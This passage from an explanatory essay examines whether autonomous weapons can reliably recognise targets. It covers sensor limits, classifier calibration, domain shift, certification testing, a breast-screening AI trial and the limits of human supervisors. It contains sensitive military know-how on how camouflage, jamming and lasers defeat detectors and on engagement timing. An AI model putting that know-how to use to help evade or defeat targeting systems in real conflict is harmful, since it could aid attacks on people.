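A moving target is easier to notice than a still one, and modellers traditionally assume that noticing it takes two-thirds as much detail. Camera movement makes a target harder to see because it blurs the picture. If the drone turns at ten degrees a second and the detector takes a hundredth of a second to respond, the picture smears across about seven pixels, when the target in the example is eight pixels wide at the recognition range.

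Detection and identification depend on the viewing angle. Observers in one smoke experiment were over 30% more likely to detect a tank from the side than from the front. In a study of aircraft, correct identification of the same target varied by as much as 60% depending on the angle. Leachtenauer therefore recommended setting the required level of detail according to the direction from which the enemy was likely to approach. A loitering munition's sensor may capture its target mostly from above, where a turret is easy to see but little of a person is visible beyond the head and shoulders.

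**Compression and jamming.** A drone usually compresses its video to fit the radio link, and modellers treat the loss as added blur. The onboard software may work from the original images while the operator gets the compressed version, so the operator can have a worse view than the machine they are supervising. Jamming the radio link can freeze or cut off the operator's picture while the drone flies on, but it doesn't blur the camera's own images. Jammers can also drown out a radar's echoes, and a laser can dazzle a camera.

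Some corrections increase the predicted range. In 1973 US Navy pilots over the Mediterranean found that they could detect ships at greater ranges than an Air Force laboratory had predicted. Underestimating the range does little harm, but a commander who trusts a 390 m recognition range on a hazy evening may send a drone to choose among shapes that nobody could recognise.

### Radar, lidar and a second viewpoint

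Designers can compensate for some of these weaknesses by adding other sensors. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes, which gives it distance and speed directly. It works in darkness and through most fog and dust, but it shows much less of an object's shape. A typical car radar uses waves about 4 mm long. With an antenna 10 cm wide, its beam would be about 39 m across at 1 km, compared with 0.24 m for one pixel of the thermal camera. (Some aircraft build finer radar images by combining echoes along their flight path.) Such a car radar could show that something large was moving towards the farm at 30 km/h, but not that it was a bus.

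Lidar does the same with laser pulses and builds up a three-dimensional set of points. It can measure a vehicle's true height and length in the dark, and would expose a painted sheet that looked like a tank to a camera. But its pulses scatter in fog and dust, and the points spread out with distance. Beams a tenth of a degree apart land 17 cm apart at 100 m and 1.7 m apart at 1 km. A second viewpoint shows what the first can't see at any resolution, such as the people on the far side of the barn.

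Cars give the best public evidence of what can happen without this variety of sensors. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, upgraded an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that the system fails to detect glare, dust and similar conditions or to warn the driver properly. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles,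 according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for the greatest distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also demanded the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Neither of the regulator's documents establishes that radar would have prevented the crashes, though the Tesla title is suggestive.

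The lack of warning matters as much as the poor visibility. A driver can take over when they know the camera is blinded, but they have no reason to if the system carries on as though the road were clear. The same would be true of a soldier watching a drone's video with a label on each vehicle. Supervision therefore depends on the machine detecting when its view is poor, and a second type of sensor can help when its readings conflict with those of the first.

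Extra sensors reduce errors most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses 10% of real targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless objects.

| Rule | Real targets missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either sensor reports a target | 1% | 9.75% |
| Act only if both report one | 19% | 0.25% |

A car with two sensors should usually brake if either one reports a pedestrian, because braking for nothing is less harmful than hitting someone. A weapon that might hit a civilian should attack only if both sensors report a valid target, even though it will miss more targets as a result. Neither rule would help much in fog if the sensors were identical cameras mounted side by side, because the fog would block both views.

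### What no sharper picture can settle

Even for judging shape, extra detail eventually stops helping. In a 1969 experiment, observers got better at identifying aircraft as the number of scan lines across the target rose to 12, but more lines brought no significant improvement.

With people, the more serious gap is between what a camera can show and what must be known to comply with the law. Sjaardema and colleagues mention research on distinguishing someone pointing a rifle from someone using an axe. That is a real achievement for a sensor, but it identifies only an object and a posture. The duty of distinction depends on the person's legal status, and a clear image of an adult holding a rifle beside a tank is compatible with several legal statuses.

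| The person is | May the unit target them? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy soldier | Yes | Membership of the armed forces |
| A civilian guarding a warehouse | No, unless taking a direct part in the fighting | The person's job and present conduct |
| A farmer protecting livestock | No, with the same exception | The same |
| A soldier who is surrendering | No | A clearly expressed intention to surrender |

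Uniforms would help separate the first two rows, which is one reason soldiers wear them. Armies have also agreed on signs that make status visible, such as a white flag or the red cross on an ambulance, and better resolution lets an attacker notice these signs sooner. But people may not wear or display them, and others can misuse them. A medic may lawfully carry a rifle for self-defence, so even seeing a weapon doesn't establish a person's status.

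The technical and ethical limits interact when a person surrenders. A raised arm about 10 cm thick spans two pixels of the example camera at roughly 210 m. The same camera has a 50% chance of recognising a target 0.75 m across at 390 m. Between those distances, a drone could have fair odds of recognising a person but much poorer odds of noticing that the person had surrendered, although the change in outline might be visible from slightly farther than 210 m. A better lens would narrow that gap, but no lens would show whether a wounded soldier lying still beside a rifle intends to use it.

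A tank's shape doesn't reveal whose side it is on. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so identifying the model, which is what Johnson means by identification, doesn't establish whether the crew is friend or enemy. Sjaardema and her co-authors cite a 1993 estimate that 15% to 20% of US Army casualties were caused by friendly fire, a problem that researchers linked to visual misidentification.

The missing facts about a person or a tank have to come from sources other than the image, such as hours of earlier observation, a radio intercept or a report from a nearby unit. A machine could receive some of these facts too, so the gap isn't always a reason for a human supervisor. Without them, a machine that reads every pixel correctly may still be unable to determine whether it is allowed to attack, and a human supervisor who has only the same image can't help. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva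 Conventions, which most states have joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt, so if neither the operator nor the software can determine who is holding the rifle, the drone must hold fire.

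## What the machine can recognise, and how that is proved

Even when a picture holds enough detail to distinguish a tank from a tractor, the software still has to label it correctly. Recognition software usually gives a number with the label, such as "tank, 97%". That number can differ widely from the probability *p* in the earlier threshold calculation.

### From pixels to a score

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar methods, treats detection as a separate stage from recognition, which it calls classification. Modern software mostly uses neural networks for both. These are long chains of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed the network labelled pictures and adjust the numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. They don't specify what a tank looks like, so the network may use anything in the training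 pictures that separates tanks from everything else.

For a new picture, the network calculates one raw value for each category on its list. A formula called softmax turns these values into scores:

score for a category = *e*^(its raw value) ÷ (the sum of *e*^(raw value) over all categories).

Suppose the raw values are 4 for tank, 2 for tractor and 1 for bus. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the score for tank is 54.6 ÷ 64.7, or 84%. If training had made every raw value twice as large, the label would still be "tank" but the score would be 98%, with no new evidence about the vehicle. The scores must also add up to 100%, so for a combine harvester, which isn't on the list of labels, the full 100% would still be divided among tank, tractor and bus.

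Softmax scores look like probabilities, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that they are not guaranteed to be calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. More accurate networks are not necessarily better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that networks had become more accurate since 2005 but were no longer well calibrated.

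Engineers can often correct the scores. In temperature scaling, they divide all the raw values by one constant, chosen so that the scores match the software's actual accuracy on a separate set of labelled pictures. Dividing the doubled values above by two would bring 98% back to 84%. But the constant suits only conditions like those in that set, so the software may again be overconfident or underconfident in new ones. Correcting the scores also doesn't improve the recognition itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

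If a drone attacks only when its confidence score is 97%, but is right 80 times out of 100 at that score, 20 in every 100 attacks hit the wrong target instead of the expected three.

### A familiar bus in an unfamiliar pose

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested image classifiers on everyday objects seen from odd angles. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire engine, against a plain background. Their main classifier, Google's Inception-v3, correctly labelled about 77% of standard test photographs and 83% of the rendered objects seen from common viewpoints, so the use of artificial images would not explain any errors at odd angles.

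The team then rotated the objects at random in all directions and moved them around the frame. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of the images. A turn of eight to ten degrees could change a right answer into a wrong one. Even counting only labels with scores of 70% or more, the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels between them. Correct labels did tend to score higher, with a typical score of 41%, compared with 21% for wrong ones.

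The resulting failure rate of 97% covers all possible poses, including buses upside down in mid-air or so far away that they fill few pixels, so it isn't an error rate for any road or battlefield. It was also measured on networks from 2018 and earlier.

Other networks also failed on most of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs failed on over 99% of them, and a detector trained on different photographs failed on 75.5%. Some overlap is expected, because a network that fails on most random poses will also fail on most of the poses another network gets wrong. Still, an army might gain very little by using a second program to check the first.

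### Changed ground, changed angle, changed paint

A domain shift is a difference between the conditions a system is trained in and those it is used in. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) examines the problem in the finer kind of radar image that aircraft build up in flight. On MSTAR, a collection of images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for over 25 years, a modern network identified 99.1% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, in both training and testing, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around the vehicles evidently differed from class to class, and the network had learned to use the difference.

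Relying on the background lowers accuracy when the scene changes. On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, networks trained in two simple scenes scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes, but 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised the score in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background was misleading the networks, but most of the loss had other causes. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

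Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A drone approaching a target in level flight at 300 m views it at about 15 degrees below horizontal from 1,100 m away along the ground, and at 45 degrees from 300 m away. If its training images all came from one of these angles, its accuracy could fall sharply at the other.

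Gaps in the training images can also push errors in a particular direction. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle but on images of ten other types only from 45 degrees away. It recognised 9% of the test images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle, and mistook almost 90% of them for one of the other 30. An army is likely to have more images of enemy tanks than of local lorries, so its software might tend to label lorries as tanks. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the aircraft compare its known viewing angle with that of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle and refer the picture to a human analyst when the gap is large.

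Shaya is the sole author of this preprint and used an AI model to help write the code and text, so the work needs independent checking. The code is public, though, and the MSTAR result agrees with studies going back to 2004.

Camouflage changes how the vehicle looks, rather than the ground around it. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its mean average precision fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. This score has a maximum of 100 and combines naming a vehicle with locating it, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. The photographs were mostly ground-level close-ups, in which the camouflaged vehicles were still easy to find but hard to tell from similar types.

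The team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, then altered some of the training pictures by laying black bars across vehicles or using an image-editing model to paint camouflage on them.

| Training pictures | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| A quarter with black bars | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
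| A quarter with painted camouflage | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Adding painted camouflage to the training images recovered nearly half of the lost performance, although the detector had not trained on any real camouflaged vehicles. Even black bars helped, presumably because they taught the detector to recognise partly hidden vehicles. But the engineers had to know which camouflage to prepare for. Multi-spectral covers, which the editing model drew poorly, brought no improvement, and an enemy can invent a cover that nobody has drawn. The test also used only 303 camouflaged images of seven vehicle types.

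Similar gains are possible with aerial images. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), some of them US Army researchers, improved detection in new places by 4% to 23% over training on the original area alone. For many systems, nobody has measured how much detection worsens in new conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026), on finding landmines from drones and ground robots, notes that few studies in that field test detectors under changed conditions, so their published scores don't show which detectors would still work.

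### Why two alerts in three can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alerts if targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, ten of which are enemy vehicles. Its software detects 95% of enemy vehicles and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless objects. On average, it will produce 9.5 true alerts (95% of 10) and 19.8 false ones (2% of 990), so about two alerts in three will be wrong.

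The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how common the targets are:

| Enemy vehicles among 1,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

A drone that is trustworthy over a column of tanks could be useless over a valley of farms. Raising the detection rate barely helps, since finding all ten enemy vehicles would only increase the share of correct alerts from 32% to 34%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a wrongful killing counts as much as 20 missed targets, an attack requires *p* to exceed about 95%. To reach that level with ten enemy vehicles in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%, or one harmless object in 2,000.

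Domain shift can make false alarms far more common. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compared detectors that look for drones in thermal images. On one set of recordings, 3% of alerts were false when the detector had trained on the same set, and 76% were false when it had trained on a different one. Inspection of the images also showed aircraft consistently mislabelled as drones. Faulty labels in the recordings make the exact figures uncertain, but a detector that made such mistakes would be dangerous in a defensive laser that fires at drones by itself, like the one Emil Michael described.

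### Cummings's case for certification

Missy Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, took these weaknesses as a reason to test weapons strictly rather than ban them. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she proposed replacing the demand for meaningful human control with a demand for "meaningful human certification". Certification means showing by testing, before use, that a system meets a stated standard under stated conditions.

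Cummings based her argument on how uncertain the target is. Planners may study a warehouse or a bridge for weeks, and its position is mapped. For such targets she considered the Tomahawk cruise missile better than a pilot, because it matches the ground below to a stored digital map and can strike with metre precision from over 1,000 miles away. Its matching software does not use machine learning. A vehicle that appears suddenly on a battlefield is much harder to identify, and she thought computer vision was too unreliable for the task. She wanted humans to keep doing it for the time being, although she stressed that they often get it wrong too.

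Certification would have two layers:

- In the strategic layer, people decide that a target is legitimate and under what conditions a weapon may attack it.
- In the design layer, testers establish that the weapon can identify and engage such a target, and respond to changing events, significantly better than humans in similar circumstances.

Manufacturers and the armed forces would both carry the burden of proof, including proof of protection against hacking. Cummings also wanted to end the American policy of shielding weapons makers from liability for battlefield accidents. Certification has some support in the US military. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the armed forces, calls the use of lethal autonomous weapons a gap in Department of War policy and proposes a framework to fill it, with certification as one of the main parts.

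Cummings's reason for keeping human supervision for moving targets is technical by the perfect-machine test. She even argued that there would be a duty to use machines that proved better than people. The strategic layer would stay human however good the machine became.

Cummings is too optimistic about fixed targets. She wrote that existing weapons make mistakes against them only when a human picks the wrong target or enters the wrong data. But approval to strike a mapped warehouse can go out of date if refugees move in, just as approval to strike a tank beside a barn can. A Tomahawk sent to a building that people chose doesn't select its own target, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, although Cummings calls such missiles autonomous. The design layer matters most for weapons that do select their own targets, and she thought those weapons could not yet pass.

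### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Cummings also developed a more general framework for dividing work between people and machines. It adds expertise to the three levels of human behaviour that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described in 1983: skills, rules and knowledge. The examples here apply the framework to the farm.

| Level | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Practised reactions that need little conscious thought | Holding the drone steady in a gust |
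| Rules | Following a procedure in a familiar situation | Aborting if a bus stops beside the tank |
| Knowledge | Reasoning about a situation that no procedure covers | Working out why a tank is towing a hay trailer |
| Expertise | Judgement from long experience under great uncertainty | Suspecting that the tank is bait |

Uncertainty increases down the table, and the case for using a human gets stronger. Machines are good candidates for skill-based tasks if their sensors work well, and for rule-based tasks if someone can write rules that fit the situation. People should keep the work that requires knowledge and expertise, perhaps with a machine's help. On this view, the Tomahawk can work alone because flying to a mapped building requires only skills and rules.

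The framework is useful for deciding where to put the human, but one task can move between levels during a mission. Labelling a tank in an open field is close to a skill. If the crew covers the tank with a net, the same task may require reasoning about what else could have that outline. Shaya's experiment with missing viewing angles suggests that software can keep labelling pictures without detecting that the task has changed, so a designer can't rely on it to alert a human at the right moment.

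### Which claims have dated

In 2026 it is too strong to describe systems that learn from data in general as "extremely brittle" and often unable to cope with the smallest change, as Cummings did. She illustrated how poor computer vision was with images of a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in odd poses, the kind that Alcorn and colleagues generated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which larger models with more training data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar images. Stein and colleagues needed only 24 photographs of each vehicle type, because their detector had already learned from large general collections of images. Training on odd poses did little to help with new objects of the same class in Alcorn and colleagues' tests, but training on painted camouflage did help with real camouflage.

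Her statement that no army was using offensive autonomous weapons on a changing battlefield is probably out of date too, if the Ukrainian account of Russia's V2U drone is right.

Her central warning has held up better. Software still fails badly in some unfamiliar conditions, and engineers can't reliably predict which pictures it will get wrong. The gap between a picture's viewing angle and the nearest angle in the training data is a rough predictor of error, but it accounts for only one cause.

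### Three thousand trials without a failure

Certification needs to specify how many tests a system must pass, as well as the standard it must meet. Suppose a manufacturer claims its drone misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* correct identifications in a row would be 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995. So after about 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the claimed failure rate.

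| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the requirement for the middle row to about 4,740 trials. Even a drone twice as good as the claim, with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A true failure rate of one in 10,000 would raise that chance to 74%. By the same reasoning, the driver-assistance engineer who aimed for one failure in 100 million hours would need 300 million hours of driving without a failure.

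These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand frames from one flight past one tank are nearly the same picture repeated, so they don't count as 3,000 trials. Success in dry fields doesn't support any claim about snow. To get the same assurance for every combination of four kinds of ground, three viewing angles and three states of camouflage, testers would need 36 sets of trials, or about 108,000 trials in all. They could run fewer by assuming that the system performs similarly in some combinations, but Shaya's results make that risky. A software update can change how the system responds, and if it does, earlier trials no longer establish the system's reliability.

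Outperforming humans is an unreliable standard for the same reason. Suppose a machine mislabels 1% of targets in clear air and 20% in smoke, while soldiers mislabel 3% and 10%. In a test where 90% of targets are in clear air, the machine does better, mislabelling 2.9% of all targets to the soldiers' 3.7%. In a battle where half the targets are in smoke, it does worse, mislabelling 10.5% to the soldiers' 6.5%. A certificate would therefore have to specify the conditions, and someone would have to stop the weapon from operating outside them.

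### A second reader in Swedish breast screening

Medical researchers have produced the kind of evidence Cummings asked for, but on a narrower question. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether software could make the second radiologist unnecessary for most women.

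In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which a computer randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists read every examination, with one reader for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. The developers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations received each score, so a 9 showed how an examination ranked against others, not a 90% chance of cancer.

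The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table takes its screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), its final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and its counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one.

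| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result met the standard because the upper limit of 1.18 is just below the 1.20 allowed. It does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The "12 per cent fewer" that Lund University announced could be due to chance.

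The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 in the AI group. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might never have harmed the patient, and Lång and colleagues list such overdiagnosis among the possible side effects still to be assessed.

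MASAI therefore supports dropping the second reader for about nine examinations in ten, which cut readings by 44%. It did not test dropping the first reader as well. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, provides some evidence on that, because it compared several ways of reading the same women's images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met ScreenTrustCAD's standard for being no worse.

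An army would struggle to run a trial like this on real attacks. Biopsies and the Swedish cancer registry eventually show which women had cancer, but after a strike nobody may be able to establish whether the dead man was a fighter, and the army that killed him often keeps the only record. The women in the trial weren't trying to defeat the software, whereas an enemy who learns which signs it looks for will change them. Mistakes also do less harm in screening. Of the 1,110 women recalled in the AI group, 772 turned out not to have cancer, about the same proportion of false alerts as in the farm example. Those women faced worry and further tests, but a strike triggered by a false alert can't be undone.

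Even the MASAI trial used only one version of one program, one maker's X-ray machines and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre, so a hospital with different equipment would have reason to check its own results.

Armies can still borrow parts of the method. They can randomise trials on a test range, hide decoys and civilian vehicles among the targets, set the acceptable error rate beforehand and have outsiders score the results. They should also test people and software together, as MASAI did. If a weapon will have an operator in the loop, testers can't tell from the software's accuracy alone how many of its mistakes the operator will catch.

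## What a human supervisor can add

How many errors a human in the loop catches can depend on what the reviewer sees. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors stops 30 wrongful attacks and lets 20 through, or 2% of the proposals. A reviewer who sees only the software's own image, with the label already on it, might catch 10% of the errors and let 45 through, or 4.5% of the proposals.

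A supervisor improves on a machine only if they have information or judgement that the machine lacks, time to use it and the power to act on it. The reviewer who caught 60% might have had a live picture from another drone, or known that friendly tanks had just entered the area.

Reviewers also turn down valid targets. If each of these reviewers rejects 10% of the 950 valid proposals, each gives up 95 lawful attacks. If one wrongful killing counts as much as 20 missed targets, the well-informed reviewer prevents harm equal to 600 missed targets. The reviewer who sees only the software's image prevents harm equal to 100, a net gain of 5 that hardly justifies the review. If a wrongful killing counts as fewer than 19 missed targets, that second reviewer does more harm than good.

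Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. A second person who catches 60% of the 20 remaining errors would leave eight. But if both people rely on the same out-of-date map, the second may catch almost none of the errors the first missed.

### The time budget for a veto

To stop an attack, a supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act. The radio link also takes time to deliver the picture and carry the command back. The times below are assumptions for a drone operator who is already watching the screen.

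| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 |
| Understand the picture | 4 |
| Decide | 3 |
| Press the abort key | 1 |
| Link delay, both ways | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** |

A drone that attacks after ten seconds unless the operator objects would give this operator one second less than needed. If the operator had to call another unit to ask who was in the barn, the time needed would run to minutes.

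A missile flying at 700 m/s reaches a ship about 14 seconds after the ship detects it at 10 km. The operator has less time than that to act, because the interceptor also needs time to fly. If the interceptor has to hit the missile 2 km from the ship, it must get there 11.4 seconds after detection. At an average of 1,000 m/s, it takes two seconds to fly that far, which leaves the operator 9.4 seconds. An operator who needs about 11 seconds would be too slow. Detecting the missile at 30 km would allow 38 seconds.

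*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper on the people who oversee automated industrial plants, argues that only a reliable automatic response will do when a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning. It concludes that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

The operator has even less time for each decision when supervising several machines. Suppose an operator watches ten drones, each of which sends an alert every ten minutes on average, at random times. Alerts arrive about once a minute. If each takes ten seconds to handle, the chance that another arrives during that time is 1 − *e*^(−10/60), or 15%. With 30 drones it is 39%. A drone whose alert has to wait may attack before the operator has looked at the alert.

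### Watching a machine that usually works

Even with plenty of time to respond, a supervisor has to be paying attention when something goes wrong. Bainbridge drew on the vigilance experiments of Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

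Operators who only watch also lose the skill they need to take over, and an emergency usually demands more skill than the ordinary job did because it requires unusual actions. These operators lack a sense of the current situation too. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called to a drone's screen by an alarm has no such preparation and would need far more than the four seconds allowed above to understand the picture.

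She argues from other people's research in her paper, and the half-hour limit comes from dull laboratory displays. Still, she described quite closely what went wrong 35 years later in Tempe, Arizona.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 43 mph struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking so that the car would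 not stop for false alarms.

Uber relied on the safety driver to cover these gaps. She had been looking at her phone, and the car gave her no warning until about 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

At 43 mph the car covered more than 100 metres in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked hard, at 7 m/s², would have stopped in about 55 metres. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The driver's brakes worked, but she wasn't watching, and the company had given one person the kind of task Bainbridge thought people couldn't sustain. An alert when the labels began to change could have left her about four seconds.

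### Taking a machine's advice

An attentive supervisor can still go wrong by trusting the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made the recommendation right or wrong, and attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

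Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident.

But switching wasn't always a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, hardly better than guessing, so it may be sensible for someone that unsure to take advice.

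In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at good and bad AI advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The figures below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

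| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were better at the task, but they were still harder to mislead after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. The public barely distinguished between the two.

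Kahn and her co-authors suggest that military education helps, but concede that they can't prove it. People weren't assigned to West Point at random, and the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure looks too high to measure distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 trials in all, and the paper counts 516.

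These results may overstate how well the supervisor of a real weapon would do, because every participant committed to an answer before seeing the advice, while operators often see the machine's label first. Missy Cummings tested a situation closer to theirs, using an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. She found that operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong. An obvious precaution is to hide the software's label until the operator has made a judgement, but this takes time, so an operator can do it for a few targets an hour but not for hundreds.

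The exercise also lasted about 12 minutes, and about half the advice in it was wrong. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software can therefore make its reviewer less useful. Suppose the share of wrong proposals falls from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer, who now seldom sees a mistake, catches 10% of the wrong proposals instead of 60%. The final error rate still falls, from 2% to 0.9%, but the reviewer stops one wrongful attack in every 1,000 proposals instead of 30.

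### Sharkey's levels of control

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, used this kind of psychology to grade the ways people control weapons. He set out the idea in *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) and judged each level in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018).

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
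| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time for a veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

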